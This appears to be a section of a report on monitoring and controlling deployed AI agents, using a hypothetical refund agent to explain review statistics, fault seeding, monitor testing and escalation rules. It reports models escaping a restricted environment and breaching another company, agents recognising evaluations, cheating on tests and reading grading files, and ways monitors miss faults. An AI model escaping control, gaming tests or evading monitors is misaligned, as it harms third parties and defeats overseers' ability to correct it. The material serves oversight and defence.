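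A monitoring program that runs every minute can still be slow to detect a problem if its data arrive late. The total delay includes waiting for the data, gathering enough evidence to raise an alarm, and waiting for somebody to read it. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) describes an extreme case in German hospitals, where annual evaluation could leave up to a year and a half between an event and any intervention.

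Short runs also leave little time for evidence to build up. Dubey tried the monitor on 771 failed runs from another project, 61% of which ended within three steps of the fault. The monitor detected only 5% of the failures at the chosen false-alarm rate. It detected about half of the failures in runs that continued for at least nine steps after the fault. The refund agent makes about five calls per run, so a monitor that relies on a pattern developing within the run will usually be too late.

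### Which actions need a check beforehand

No review schedule can prevent an irreversible action that an agent takes between reviews. PocketOS, for example, lost its database in nine seconds. More frequent review can only limit how many times a fault repeats. If a fault causes 20 wrong payments a day, a daily review could stop it after about 20, while a weekly one might allow 140.

Whether an action is reversible is often less obvious than it seems. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

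1. Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever has to undo the action can write that state back without another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A refund fails the second condition, because the retailer needs the customer or the payment firm to cooperate. A message to a customer fails the third as soon as it arrives. A new note in the agent's memory meets all three only until another run uses it.

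Delay can make a reversible action harder to reverse. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased edits that somebody else had made since the agent's change, and removing a database table that an agent had created deleted a row that someone had added later. In both cases the system looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, despite the lost work.

The researchers sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 (calls that only read data) to R4 (disclosures to outsiders and any call the software doesn't recognise). By default, their software asks for approval from R2 upwards, which covers 172 (32%) of the 536 tools in their registry. The labels are drafts. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, 75 ratings matched the registry and 67 were higher, so an operator should classify its own tools.

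Asking for approval of everything in the upper classes would overwhelm most teams. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs, and their software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 per run. At that rate, the refund agent would produce roughly 1,600 requests a day.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests a much lighter monitoring burden. In a sample of about a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although Claude made these classifications and Anthropic could see each call only in isolation. An individual agent's share can also differ greatly from this average. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the refund agent's roughly 750 messages and 750 refunds a day make up 30% of its calls.

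The retailer therefore has to consider the possible loss as well. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which proposes a similar classification, counts an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive. By that definition a mistaken $15 refund hardly matters, since the retailer can write off the money. These checks would suit the refund agent:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | How soon it does harm | Suitable check |
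|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an order | There is nothing to undo unless the data reach someone else | Seconds, if the order belongs to a stranger | Automatic comparison of customer numbers before the agent receives the result |
| Small refund | Only with the customer's help, but the loss is small | Immediately | Rules and running totals before payment, then sampled review |
| Refund near the $100 limit, or over the customer's total | Only with the customer's help | Immediately | Approval by a member of staff |
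| Message to a customer | No | Immediately | Automatic check for other people's data before sending |
| Refusal of a valid refund | Usually, by paying later | Days | Daily review, and a review after any complaint |
| New memory entry | Yes, until another run uses it | Days or weeks | Automatic log, with weekly review of entries that many runs read |

### Events that should prompt re-evaluation

A fixed schedule works best while the agent and its surroundings stay much the same. After a change, earlier results may no longer apply. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that when a monitor detects such a change, operators may need to suspend their old calibration and rebuild it.

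| Event | Why earlier results may not apply | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Model or product update | The same request can lead to different calls | Run the regression set and canary tasks, then review the first live runs |
| Tool update | The agent may misread a new description or result | Compare the tool's responses with saved ones, and rerun tasks that use it |
| New user group | Its requests may differ from any the agent has handled | Review that group's runs separately |
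| Memory migration | A new storage system may drop entries or their context | Run the same tasks with the old and the migrated memory |
| Detected provider change | The agent may have changed even though its settings have not | Run the canary tasks the same day |
| Wider permissions | A familiar mistake can now do more damage | Recheck which calls need approval |
| Serious incident or near miss | It reveals a failure that the monitor didn't cover | Search past traces for similar cases |

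Provider changes are probably rare enough for the retailer to respond to each one. Chauvin and colleagues found about two suspected changes per endpoint a year at Fireworks and Lambda, and fewer at several other providers.

Staff often need to review more runs for a while when a new group of users arrives. Suppose business customers start using the refund agent and account for 50 of its 1,000 daily runs. A random 5% sample would include only two or three of their runs a day, so reading 300 of them would take four months. If staff read every business run, they would reach 300 in six days.

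### How many runs staff have to review

Suppose 1% of the refund agent's runs fail and the retailer wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the usual approximation is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

The number 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test for a rise, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The numerator is about 0.164 + 0.118 = 0.282. Dividing it by 0.01 and squaring the result gives about 790 runs. In that many runs, staff would expect about eight failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and they would raise an alarm at 13 or more.

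| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Runs to review | At 50 reviews a day | At 200 reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,830 | 57 days, about 850 failures | 14 days, about 210 failures |
| 2% | 790 | 16 days, about 320 failures | 4 days, about 80 failures |
| 3% | 240 | 5 days, about 140 failures | 1 day, about 35 failures |

The failure counts cover all 1,000 daily runs. In the middle row, half of the failures would have happened at the old rate, so the rise adds about 160 failures at 50 reviews a day and about 40 at 200.

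The calculation also assumes that the retailer knows the old rate exactly. If it found ten failures in 1,000 reviews in March, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. Comparing the two periods fairly takes about 1,800 reviews from each, so it is worth reviewing more runs than usual while establishing the baseline.

### When staff find no failures

Some failures are so rare that a sample may contain none. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that a complication can happen even if it has never occurred in their operations. They recommended a formula, often called the rule of three, that they credit to Hanley. If *n* cases include no failure, and *n* is above 30, the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

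If staff review 300 randomly chosen runs and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 correct runs in a row would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). For an agent with 1,000 runs a day, that could still mean up to about ten failures a day. To lower the limit to 0.1%, staff would need to review about 3,000 runs without finding a failure, which would take 60 days at 50 reviews a day.

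The rule covers only failures reviewers can recognise, and it assumes the failure rate stayed the same. If the provider replaced the model yesterday, 290 of the 300 clean runs may have come from the old one.

### Why daily tests raise false alarms

The retailer might prefer to run a statistical test every morning instead of waiting 16 days. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and uses new runs, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is:

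1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

To keep the chance of any false alarm in a month at 5%, each daily test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.17%, which would make it much less likely to detect a real change.

Testing all the accumulated runs again each morning makes false alarms build up more slowly, because the tests overlap, but with enough looks one becomes almost certain. Statisticians have known this for decades, and *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Armitage and colleagues from 1969. Operators still make the mistake with AI systems. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains the problem and the tests that avoid it, but its evaluation uses simple thresholds.

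### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from one review to the next. The older Shewhart chart compares only the latest observation or batch with a limit, so it can miss a small, lasting change, though it works well for large, sudden ones. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) applies a Shewhart chart to groups of agents.

The statistician E. S. Page introduced CUSUM in 1954, in *Continuous inspection schemes*. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes later proofs that, under standard assumptions, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average detection delay of any method with the same rate of false alarms.

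For reviews that end in "correct" or "failed", Hubig and colleagues give this version:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

Cₜ is the total after review *t*, and Wₜ is the weight of that review:

- after a failure, W = ln(p₁ ÷ p₀)
- after a correct run, W = ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))

For a rise from 1% to 2%, each failure adds 0.69 and each correct run subtracts about 0.01. The total never goes below zero, so a long good period can't build up credit that hides a later decline. Suppose the total is at zero and the retailer has set an alarm limit of 3.5:

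| Failure | Correct runs since the last failure | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n/a | 0.69 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 20 | 1.47 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.06 |
| 5 | 30 | 2.45 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.99 |
| 7 | 10 | 3.58 (alarm) |

The alarm comes after seven failures in 132 reviews, which is less than three days' work at 50 a day.

At the normal rate of 1%, this chart would raise a false alarm about once every 12,300 reviews on average, or every eight months. The chance of a false alarm in any 30 days is about 10%, compared with 79% for the daily tests. The chart would detect a rise to 2% after about 710 reviews on average, or 14 days. That is only slightly fewer than the fixed sample of 790, but the fixed sample would often take longer in practice because a change usually begins partway through a batch. The chart detects bigger changes much faster, catching a rise to 5% in about three days, while a fixed test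 would still need its full sample.

The chart is sensitive to the rates the retailer chooses. If the normal rate were really 1.2% instead of 1%, false alarms would come about every three months instead of every eight. A rise to only 1.4% would be hard to detect, because correct runs would subtract slightly more than failures add. An alarm would then take about 2,300 reviews on average, or more than six weeks. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses CUSUM to decide when an agent should stop relying on a stored memory, notes that most analyses of wrongly tuned charts leave out such cases. A second chart tuned to a smaller rise would help, but it would add some false alarms.

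Hubig and colleagues recommend setting the limit by simulation:

1. Generate many sequences of reviews at the normal failure rate.
2. Calculate the chart for each sequence and note its highest total.
3. For a 5% chance of a false alarm over that number of reviews, set the limit so that only 5% of the highest totals exceed it.

In simulations of small hospitals, most charts failed to detect a real decline within a year because there were so few cases. Charts would have the same problem with an agent that handles only a few runs a week, so its operator would do better to read every run.

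A general guarantee is also available, but it requires more reviews. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows that a limit of ln(1/α) ensures an average of at least 1/α observations between false alarms. The proof doesn't require the runs to be independent, which is useful when one faulty product leads to a cluster of similar requests. For one false alarm in 12,300 reviews, however, the limit would be about 9.4, and detecting a rise to 2% would take about 2,200 reviews instead of 710.

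### Tests that remain valid at every look

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. After a model update, the retailer may instead want a single answer to whether the new version fails more often, with a firm limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It can use a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and changes after each review:

M = (p₁ ÷ p₀)^failures × ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))^correct runs

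If the failure rate hasn't risen, the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This result, Ville's inequality, dates from the 1930s. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game continues. The retailer can therefore check M after every run and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with a total false-alarm chance of at most 5%.

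The 132 reviews above included seven failures and 125 correct runs, which gives:

M = 2⁷ × (0.98 ÷ 0.99)¹²⁵ ≈ 36

This is above 20, so the test would also raise an alarm. If 200 correct runs had come before them, M would be only about 5, because earlier good results count in this test. It therefore suits a change with a known starting date, such as an update, while CUSUM is better for a change that could begin on any day. If the new version's failure rate were 2%, the test would need a little over 800 reviews on average to detect it, about the same as the fixed sample. However, staff could act as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

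The same idea provides confidence intervals that stay valid no matter how often staff look at them. According to Howard and colleagues, these intervals can be less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to language-model agents. *E-valuator* (2025) works within a single run. After each step, a separate verifier scores the trajectory so far. The monitor then calculates how much more common that series of scores is in failed runs than in successful ones, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the guarantee is weaker in practice because it depends on the sample of runs used for calibration. Even with the full guarantee, α = 5% would allow about 50 false alarms across the refund agent's 990 successful runs each day.

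Sequential tests can also reduce the work of re-evaluation. *CELEUS* (2026) and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describe methods that choose the most informative test questions and let the evaluator stop once the result is precise enough. A retailer could use such methods to shorten a large regression test after each update. *CELEUS* assumes that the model stays fixed during the evaluation, so it isn't a method for detecting drift.

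### What reviews cost, and which runs to choose

If a review takes ten minutes and staff time costs $30 an hour, each review costs $5. Reviewing 200 runs a day instead of 50 adds $750 a day, or about $274,000 a year. When the failure rate doubles, the extra reviews reveal it 12 days sooner and prevent about 120 additional failures. If each failure costs $40, that saves $4,800. With one such change a year, the extra reviews would pay for themselves only if each failure cost at least about $2,300.

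It is usually cheaper to increase reviews only when there is a reason. *A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a system that samples at a constant rate until CUSUM raises an alarm. It then collects data as fast as possible until the alarm clears or the operator stops the process. The retailer could set a warning limit on its chart and move from 50 to 200 reviews a day whenever the total is above 2.

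Reviews are also more likely to find failures when they focus on riskier runs. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 daily runs involve large refunds. If six of those fail and four of the other 900 fail, the failure rate is 6% for large refunds and 1% overall.

| Daily reviews | Failures found a day | Unadjusted failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 0.5 | 1% |
| 30 large refunds and 20 others | 1.9 | 3.8% |
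| 50 large refunds | 3 | 6% |

The retailer finds nearly four times as many failures with the mixed sample as with the random one, but the mixed sample's unadjusted failure rate is misleading. To correct it, the retailer calculates the failure rate for each group and weights it by the group's share of all runs. In this example, the corrected estimate is about as precise as the random sample's. Reviewing only large refunds would find the most failures but miss any new problem among the other 900 runs.

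Hubig and colleagues' chart can also adjust for risk by giving each run a weight based on its normal chance of failure. A correct large refund then lowers the total about 13 times as much as a correct ordinary run, so deliberately choosing risky cases doesn't by itself set off the alarm.

For serious failures that should almost never happen, such as leaks of other customers' data, the retailer could borrow a method from factories. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes a plan by H. F. Dodge in which an inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a fraction, and returns to full inspection after any defect. The plan would be a poor choice for ordinary refund mistakes, because at a 1% failure rate and 50 reviews a day, staff would return to full inspection about every two days.

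## Testing whether the monitoring works

If nobody sees an alarm from the refund agent's monitor for a week, the agent may have worked properly. The monitor may also have missed a fault, the traces may have stopped reaching it, or an alarm may have gone to somebody who has left the company.

A week without an alarm is stronger evidence that no new fault began if the monitor has high recall, which is the share of real faults it catches. Suppose a new fault has a 10% chance of beginning in any given week. After a week without an alarm, the chance that one began that week falls to about 1.6% if recall is 85%, but only to about 7% if recall is 30%.

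Few operators know their monitor's recall. Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for monitoring deployed AI systems as "nascent", so a deployer that buys a monitoring product should probably test it before relying on it.

### Seeding known faults

The most direct test is to plant known faults and count how many the monitoring finds. The retailer can plant them in copies of its traces, so no customer receives a wrong payment.

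The retailer can imitate a tool-use deviation by changing a single run, for example by adding look-ups of other customers' orders. To imitate a sequence-level fault, it has to alter several runs, such as by adding six permitted refunds to one customer over three weeks. Imitating drift takes thousands of altered runs, because the retailer has to remove the policy check from a slowly growing share of refund runs. The test set should also include unaltered copies, and reviewers shouldn't know which runs were altered.

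A test of the monitoring should cover every step through the human reviewers' decisions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a research summary on how AI companies review their own agents' actions afterwards, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but that later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. It therefore recommends that companies also report how many synthetic attacks reach human review and how many of those the reviewers escalate.

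Suppose the retailer seeds 40 faults and gets these results:

| Kind of fault | Seeded | Flagged by the monitor | Sent to staff | Recognised by staff | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 13 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 58% to 96% |
| Sequence-level behaviour | 13 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 42% to 87% |
| Tool-use deviation | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 78% to 100% |
| Total | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 71% to 93% |

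The monitor flagged 38 of the 40 faults (95%), but an automatic filter dismissed two of those flags and staff dismissed another two. Recall for the whole process is therefore 34 out of 40, or 85%. With so few faults, the true figure could plausibly be from about 71% to 93%, and the results for each kind of fault are even less certain. Narrowing the overall interval to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 200 faults.

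Filters need this kind of test because they remove so many findings from human review. In Boston and colleagues' audit experiment, fixed rules sent 10,210 minor findings to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people, reducing the number for human review by a factor of 43. But 220 of the 243 came from the simulator's hidden system files, so reviewers would have spent most of their time on a false problem. Seeding serious faults would show whether such rules also send real problems to automatic tracking, where nobody reads them.

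The retailer can instead plant faults in the agent's inputs, such as a wrong delivery date in a test order. It must then check that each fault changed what the agent did. Boston and colleagues planted faults that made no detectable difference, because the agent was too broken to react to them.

### Why planted faults are easier to find

A person who plants a fault usually thinks of the same failures as the person who wrote the monitor's rules. If both think of refunds issued without a policy check, the monitor will do well on that fault, but the test won't show how it handles failures neither of them considered. Planted faults also tend to be obvious, whereas a real improper refund often comes with a plausible story from the customer and a sensible explanation from the agent.

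Published results are consistent with this. Claude Code's judge missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic data leaks, though the two sets also differed in the kind of behaviour. Dubey's statistical monitor did far worse on natural failures than on injected ones.

The retailer can make its test harder by asking someone who didn't build the monitor to write the faults, and by basing them on complaints and past mistakes. Varying the size of the faults also helps. If the monitor detects a 40% fall in policy checks within a week but never detects a 10% fall, the retailer knows roughly how small a drift it can expect to find.

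### Auditing the runs that raised no alarm

Seeding can't reveal failures that nobody has imagined. For those, staff have to read a random sample of the runs the monitor cleared.

Suppose they read 300 cleared runs, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes per run, and find no failures. By the rule of three, up to about 10 of the roughly 975 runs the monitor clears each day could still be failures.

The seeded test gives a lower estimate of missed failures. If staff confirm five real failures a day and recall is 85%, about 5.9 occur and the monitor misses roughly one. Across the interval for recall, the number missed ranges from about 0.4 to 2 a day. This estimate assumes that real failures are as easy to find as planted ones. The audit doesn't rely on that assumption, but its 300 runs are too few to confirm or rule out the seeded test's estimate.

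If staff had found two failures in the 300 runs, the best estimates would be about 6.5 missed failures a day and a recall of about 43%, though two failures in 300 runs are consistent with anywhere from about 1 to 23 missed failures a day. Finding two would still be a good reason to read more runs before trusting the 85%.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they recognise only 80% of the failures they read, finding none in 300 runs could still mean up to about 12 missed failures a day, instead of 10. The retailer can estimate how often they miss failures by mixing some seeded runs into the audit sample without telling them.

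Evidence from outside the monitoring system can also reveal missed failures. An article on OpenAI's alignment blog describes using reasoning models to search users' reactions for signs that a model didn't help them, including cases where the users hadn't noticed a problem. For the refund agent, such signs might include a customer writing again the next day or repeating the same question. But a customer who receives an undeserved refund has little reason to react.

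Checking a monitor against employee reports can also make it look better than it is. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every transcript that employees independently flagged. If employees notice only the obvious cases, this is little evidence that the monitor catches subtler ones.

### Replaying incidents: OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

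Past incidents are more realistic test cases than invented ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on October 29, describes how the company monitors the agents it uses and tests internally. The system has four automated layers, followed by a human response:

| Layer | Name | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity |
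| 1 | Model-based reviewer | Conversations and tool use |
| 2 | Investigative agent | Transcripts and system records |
| 3 | Automated investigation | Cases that need further inquiry |

webindia123's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) reports that the system covers every evaluation and reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI checks the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to make it fail.

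During an internal cybersecurity test that OpenAI disclosed in July, its models escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

When OpenAI replayed the incident, the upgraded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the actual breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to stop the models.

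The replay is useful but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI upgraded the system after learning what had gone wrong. A fairer test would use incidents that the system's builders had not seen. The replay also measured only how soon the alert would have come, so it can't show how quickly people would have acted on it.

A live incident in September provides better evidence on both points. A model reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. According to webindia123, the system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning to strengthen its safeguards. However, we can't tell from one success how many incidents the system missed.

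*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers also found gaps in the coverage of the system as it stood on July 21.

### Timing the path from fault to response

A test should record when the fault begins, when the alarm goes off, when a person opens it and when somebody stops the agent. Suppose the retailer starts a drill at 7 p.m. on a Friday. The alarm goes off within 12 minutes, but nobody opens it until 9 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours after the fault began. A real fault that causes 20 wrong payments a day would have caused about 52 by then. A weekend rota would prevent most of them, but a faster detector would make almost no difference because it could save at most 12 minutes.

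A time limit can make stopping an incident less dependent on how quickly staff decide. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if its teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, an incident flagged after 15 minutes should stop within 45 minutes of starting, even if staff are still unsure. The retailer could test a similar rule by running an unannounced drill and checking whether the agent's refund tool shuts off on time.

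### How reliable judging models are

Many monitors use a language model as a judge, so the retailer also has to test whether the judge is accurate and consistent. Boston and colleagues cite research in which such judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but tended to favour longer answers and were sensitive to the order of the answers.

Judges did badly at recognising failed agent runs in the studies of simulated customer service, and a judge's agreement with people about which answer they prefer doesn't show that it can recognise such failures. Judges can also change their verdict when only the wording changes, as they did with the reworded attacks in Azarafrooz's benchmark.

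The retailer can measure consistency by giving the judge the same 500 trajectories twice, but the percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If a judge flagged 5% of runs purely at random, its two sets of verdicts would still match for 90.5% of runs (0.95² + 0.05²), because it would clear most runs both times. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

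A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the verdicts match for 94% of runs and chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, kappa is only (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A high kappa doesn't prove that the judge is right, because the judge could make the same mistake both times. The retailer also needs trajectories that people have labelled, including difficult ones that two people first labelled differently.

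### Agents that recognise a test

Seeded traces test the monitor, while canary tasks test the agent, which may behave differently if it recognises the test. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem in its section on fixed tests, and describes monitoring during use and adversarial audits as further sources of evidence.

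Agents may also find a way to pass a test without doing the task. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating meant exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. Some of the agents that Bühler and colleagues observed also read the files used to grade them.

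The retailer can look for this problem by comparing canaries with live runs. Suppose the refund agent skips the policy check in 6.7% of live refunds but in only 2 of 500 canaries, when about 33 would be expected at the live rate. The agent may have recognised the canaries, perhaps because every test customer has the same address, or the canaries may be easier than live requests. If the retailer builds new canaries from last week's requests and the gap disappears, the old ones were a poor guide to live behaviour. The retailer should also keep the expected answers where the agent can't read them.

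### How monitoring decays

A monitor that passes these tests may fail them later. If it relies on a language model, an update to that model can change its verdicts. The retailer should rerun its labelled trajectories after each update and compare individual verdicts as well as the total, because a new version may detect five additional failures but miss five that the old version caught, leaving the total unchanged.

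People tend to raise alarm thresholds because false alarms annoy them every day, while missed failures go unnoticed. Suppose five real failures occur a day, and the monitor raises 24 alarms, of which 4.5 are real on average. The retailer then raises the threshold until it gets 12 alarms a day, of which three are real. The monitor now misses two failures a day instead of one every two days. But the share of alarms that are real rises from 19% to 25%, and managers see fewer confirmed failures, so the agent appears to have improved. Running the same 40 seeded faults before and after the change would help reveal the increase in missed failures.

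Reviewers can also become less attentive, as the testers in Anthropic's study of command approvals did after many requests. The retailer could add two seeded runs a day to the review queue, or about 60 a month. If staff recognise 55 of them in one month and 40 in the next, they probably need shorter shifts or fewer false alarms.

New tools can fall outside the monitoring. Suppose the retailer gives the agent a sixth tool, which issues store credit. The refund rules don't apply to it, and refund totals may fall because the agent now gives credit instead. A program can check each day's traces for tools the monitor doesn't cover and raise an alarm if it finds any.

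Even a small gap in monitoring coverage can matter if it contains unusual work. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in bespoke or local setups. That traffic may differ from the rest, so a low failure rate in the monitored traffic is weak evidence about it.

Between full tests, the retailer can send one obvious seeded fault through the live monitoring system every hour, marked so that it doesn't affect the baseline. If the expected alarm doesn't arrive within ten minutes, a separate program should contact the person on duty, because the monitoring has probably stopped working.

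## Turning an alarm into a named person's duty

A monitor can pass every test and still prevent nothing if nobody has to act on its alarms. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had this problem in 2012 with ordinary trading software. According to the US financial regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a technician had missed one of eight servers during an update. From about 8 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails about the resulting error, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The missed server then turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

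Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read such messages. After the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account, but their screen didn't show the account's limit, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect the system. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers.

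Knight settled without admitting or denying these findings. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineering blog post, objects that a regulator doesn't need a complete picture of what happened and only has to point out the gap between how a firm prescribes work and how people do it. The emails look like a clearer warning now than they probably did that morning, and that is a good reason to decide in advance which messages count as alarms.

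### The parts of an accountability trigger

An accountability trigger is a stated condition that obliges a named person to take a stated action by a stated time. It has seven parts.

| Part | What it states | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | What the monitor counts, and over what period | Two people understand "unusual refunds" differently |
| Threshold | The value at which the duty begins | Staff watch a number rise and wait for someone else to call it a problem |
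| Evidence to preserve | What to copy before anyone changes the system | A repair deletes the cause |
| Responsible person | One name for every hour of the week, and a deputy | Everyone in a group assumes that a colleague has replied |
| Deadline | How long the person has, counted from the alarm | A Friday alarm waits until Monday |
| Required action | The least that the person must do | Staff improvise on a live system |
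| Condition for resuming | What must be true before normal work restarts, and who decides | The fault returns, or a useful tool stays off for months |

Participants in the NIST workshops asked for "deviation thresholds" that would prompt a correction or a review. A threshold is only one of the seven parts, and it doesn't specify who has to make the correction.

Operators responding in a hurry can easily lose evidence. If an engineer deletes a misleading note from the refund agent's memory before copying it, nobody can later establish which runs read it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends preserving logs, conversation history and memory snapshots, along with a timeline and a record of decisions. Software can save most of this when the alarm goes off, so that collecting evidence doesn't delay the response.

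### Matching the response to the harm

Boston and colleagues sort their findings with a four-level severity scale, which they adapted from MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety. The last two columns apply the scale to the refund agent.

| Level | Meaning | Response in the study | Example for the refund agent | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | The failure compromises the whole process | Escalate immediately and halt automated work | It sends customers other people's addresses | Stop the agent |
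| 2. Critical | Results are materially wrong, or significant findings are missing | A person reviews results before anyone relies on them | Refunds without a policy check more than double | Require approval, withdraw the refund tool or roll back |
| 3. Marginal | Results are worse but usable | Review samples periodically | It asks customers for details it already has | Read a sample of runs |
| 4. Negligible | The failure has little effect on operations | Handle automatically or defer | It looks up the customer's own order twice | Log it |

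The experiment produced only level 2 and level 3 findings, so it didn't test when to halt a system. It also routed findings by severity alone, although the full method also uses how likely a failure is to recur and how much of the system it affects. Those factors matter for the refund agent, because one small refund without a policy check is a marginal failure but 50 a day are a critical one.

The responses to a critical failure have different trade-offs. Approving all 750 daily refunds would take staff 25 hours a day, even at two minutes each, so the retailer should require approval only for the kind of refund that has gone wrong. Withdrawing the refund tool lets the agent keep answering questions about deliveries. Rolling back restores earlier instructions, memory or software, but the retailer must have saved the old version, and the provider must still offer the old model. As Knight's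 staff discovered, a rollback can also make things worse, so the retailer should test it before an emergency.

### The harm done by stopping midway

An agent that stops halfway through a task can leave the work in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. *MI9* (2025), a proposed system for controlling agents while they run, gives the example of a trading agent that stops before it has hedged its positions. The refund agent might stop after paying a customer but before recording the payment. The customer, having heard nothing, would write again, and a staff member could pay the refund a second time.

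*MI9* proposes gradual containment. It begins with closer monitoring and human checkpoints for risky decisions. Then it lets the agent finish its current task but not plan new ones, withdraws particular tools, or moves the agent to an environment where tools return realistic responses but have no outside effect. Termination is a last resort. If the agent has started other agents, they may have to lose the same permissions, because otherwise it could keep using a withdrawn tool through them.

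The evidence for this design comes from 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Models from the same family wrote the scenarios and judged the results. *MI9* detected 99.8% of violations but blocked only 58% of attempts as they happened. The test didn't measure the damage that containment might cause.

*AIR* (2026) goes further and has the agent carry out the repair. After each tool call, fixed rules check whether the call has caused an incident. If it has, the agent follows a prescribed remedy, then writes a new rule to block similar actions in later tasks. This could be quick, but the check comes after the call, so a refund, for example, would already have gone out. A person should probably approve the new rule, since the agent writing it has just made the mistake.

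Stopping the refund agent cleanly is fairly simple. If a run takes two minutes, only one or two are in progress at once on average. The software can block new runs, let those that have already issued a refund finish their records, and give staff a list of the rest. The backlog is a bigger problem, because stopping the agent for a full day would leave staff about 750 refunds to handle.

### Who knew what when nobody changed the configuration

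A deployer whose settings log shows no new entry may think someone else is at fault. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, bases responsibility on what each party supplies or changes. This rule works well when a provider or tool supplier has changed something, but less well when the agent's own memory caused the fault.

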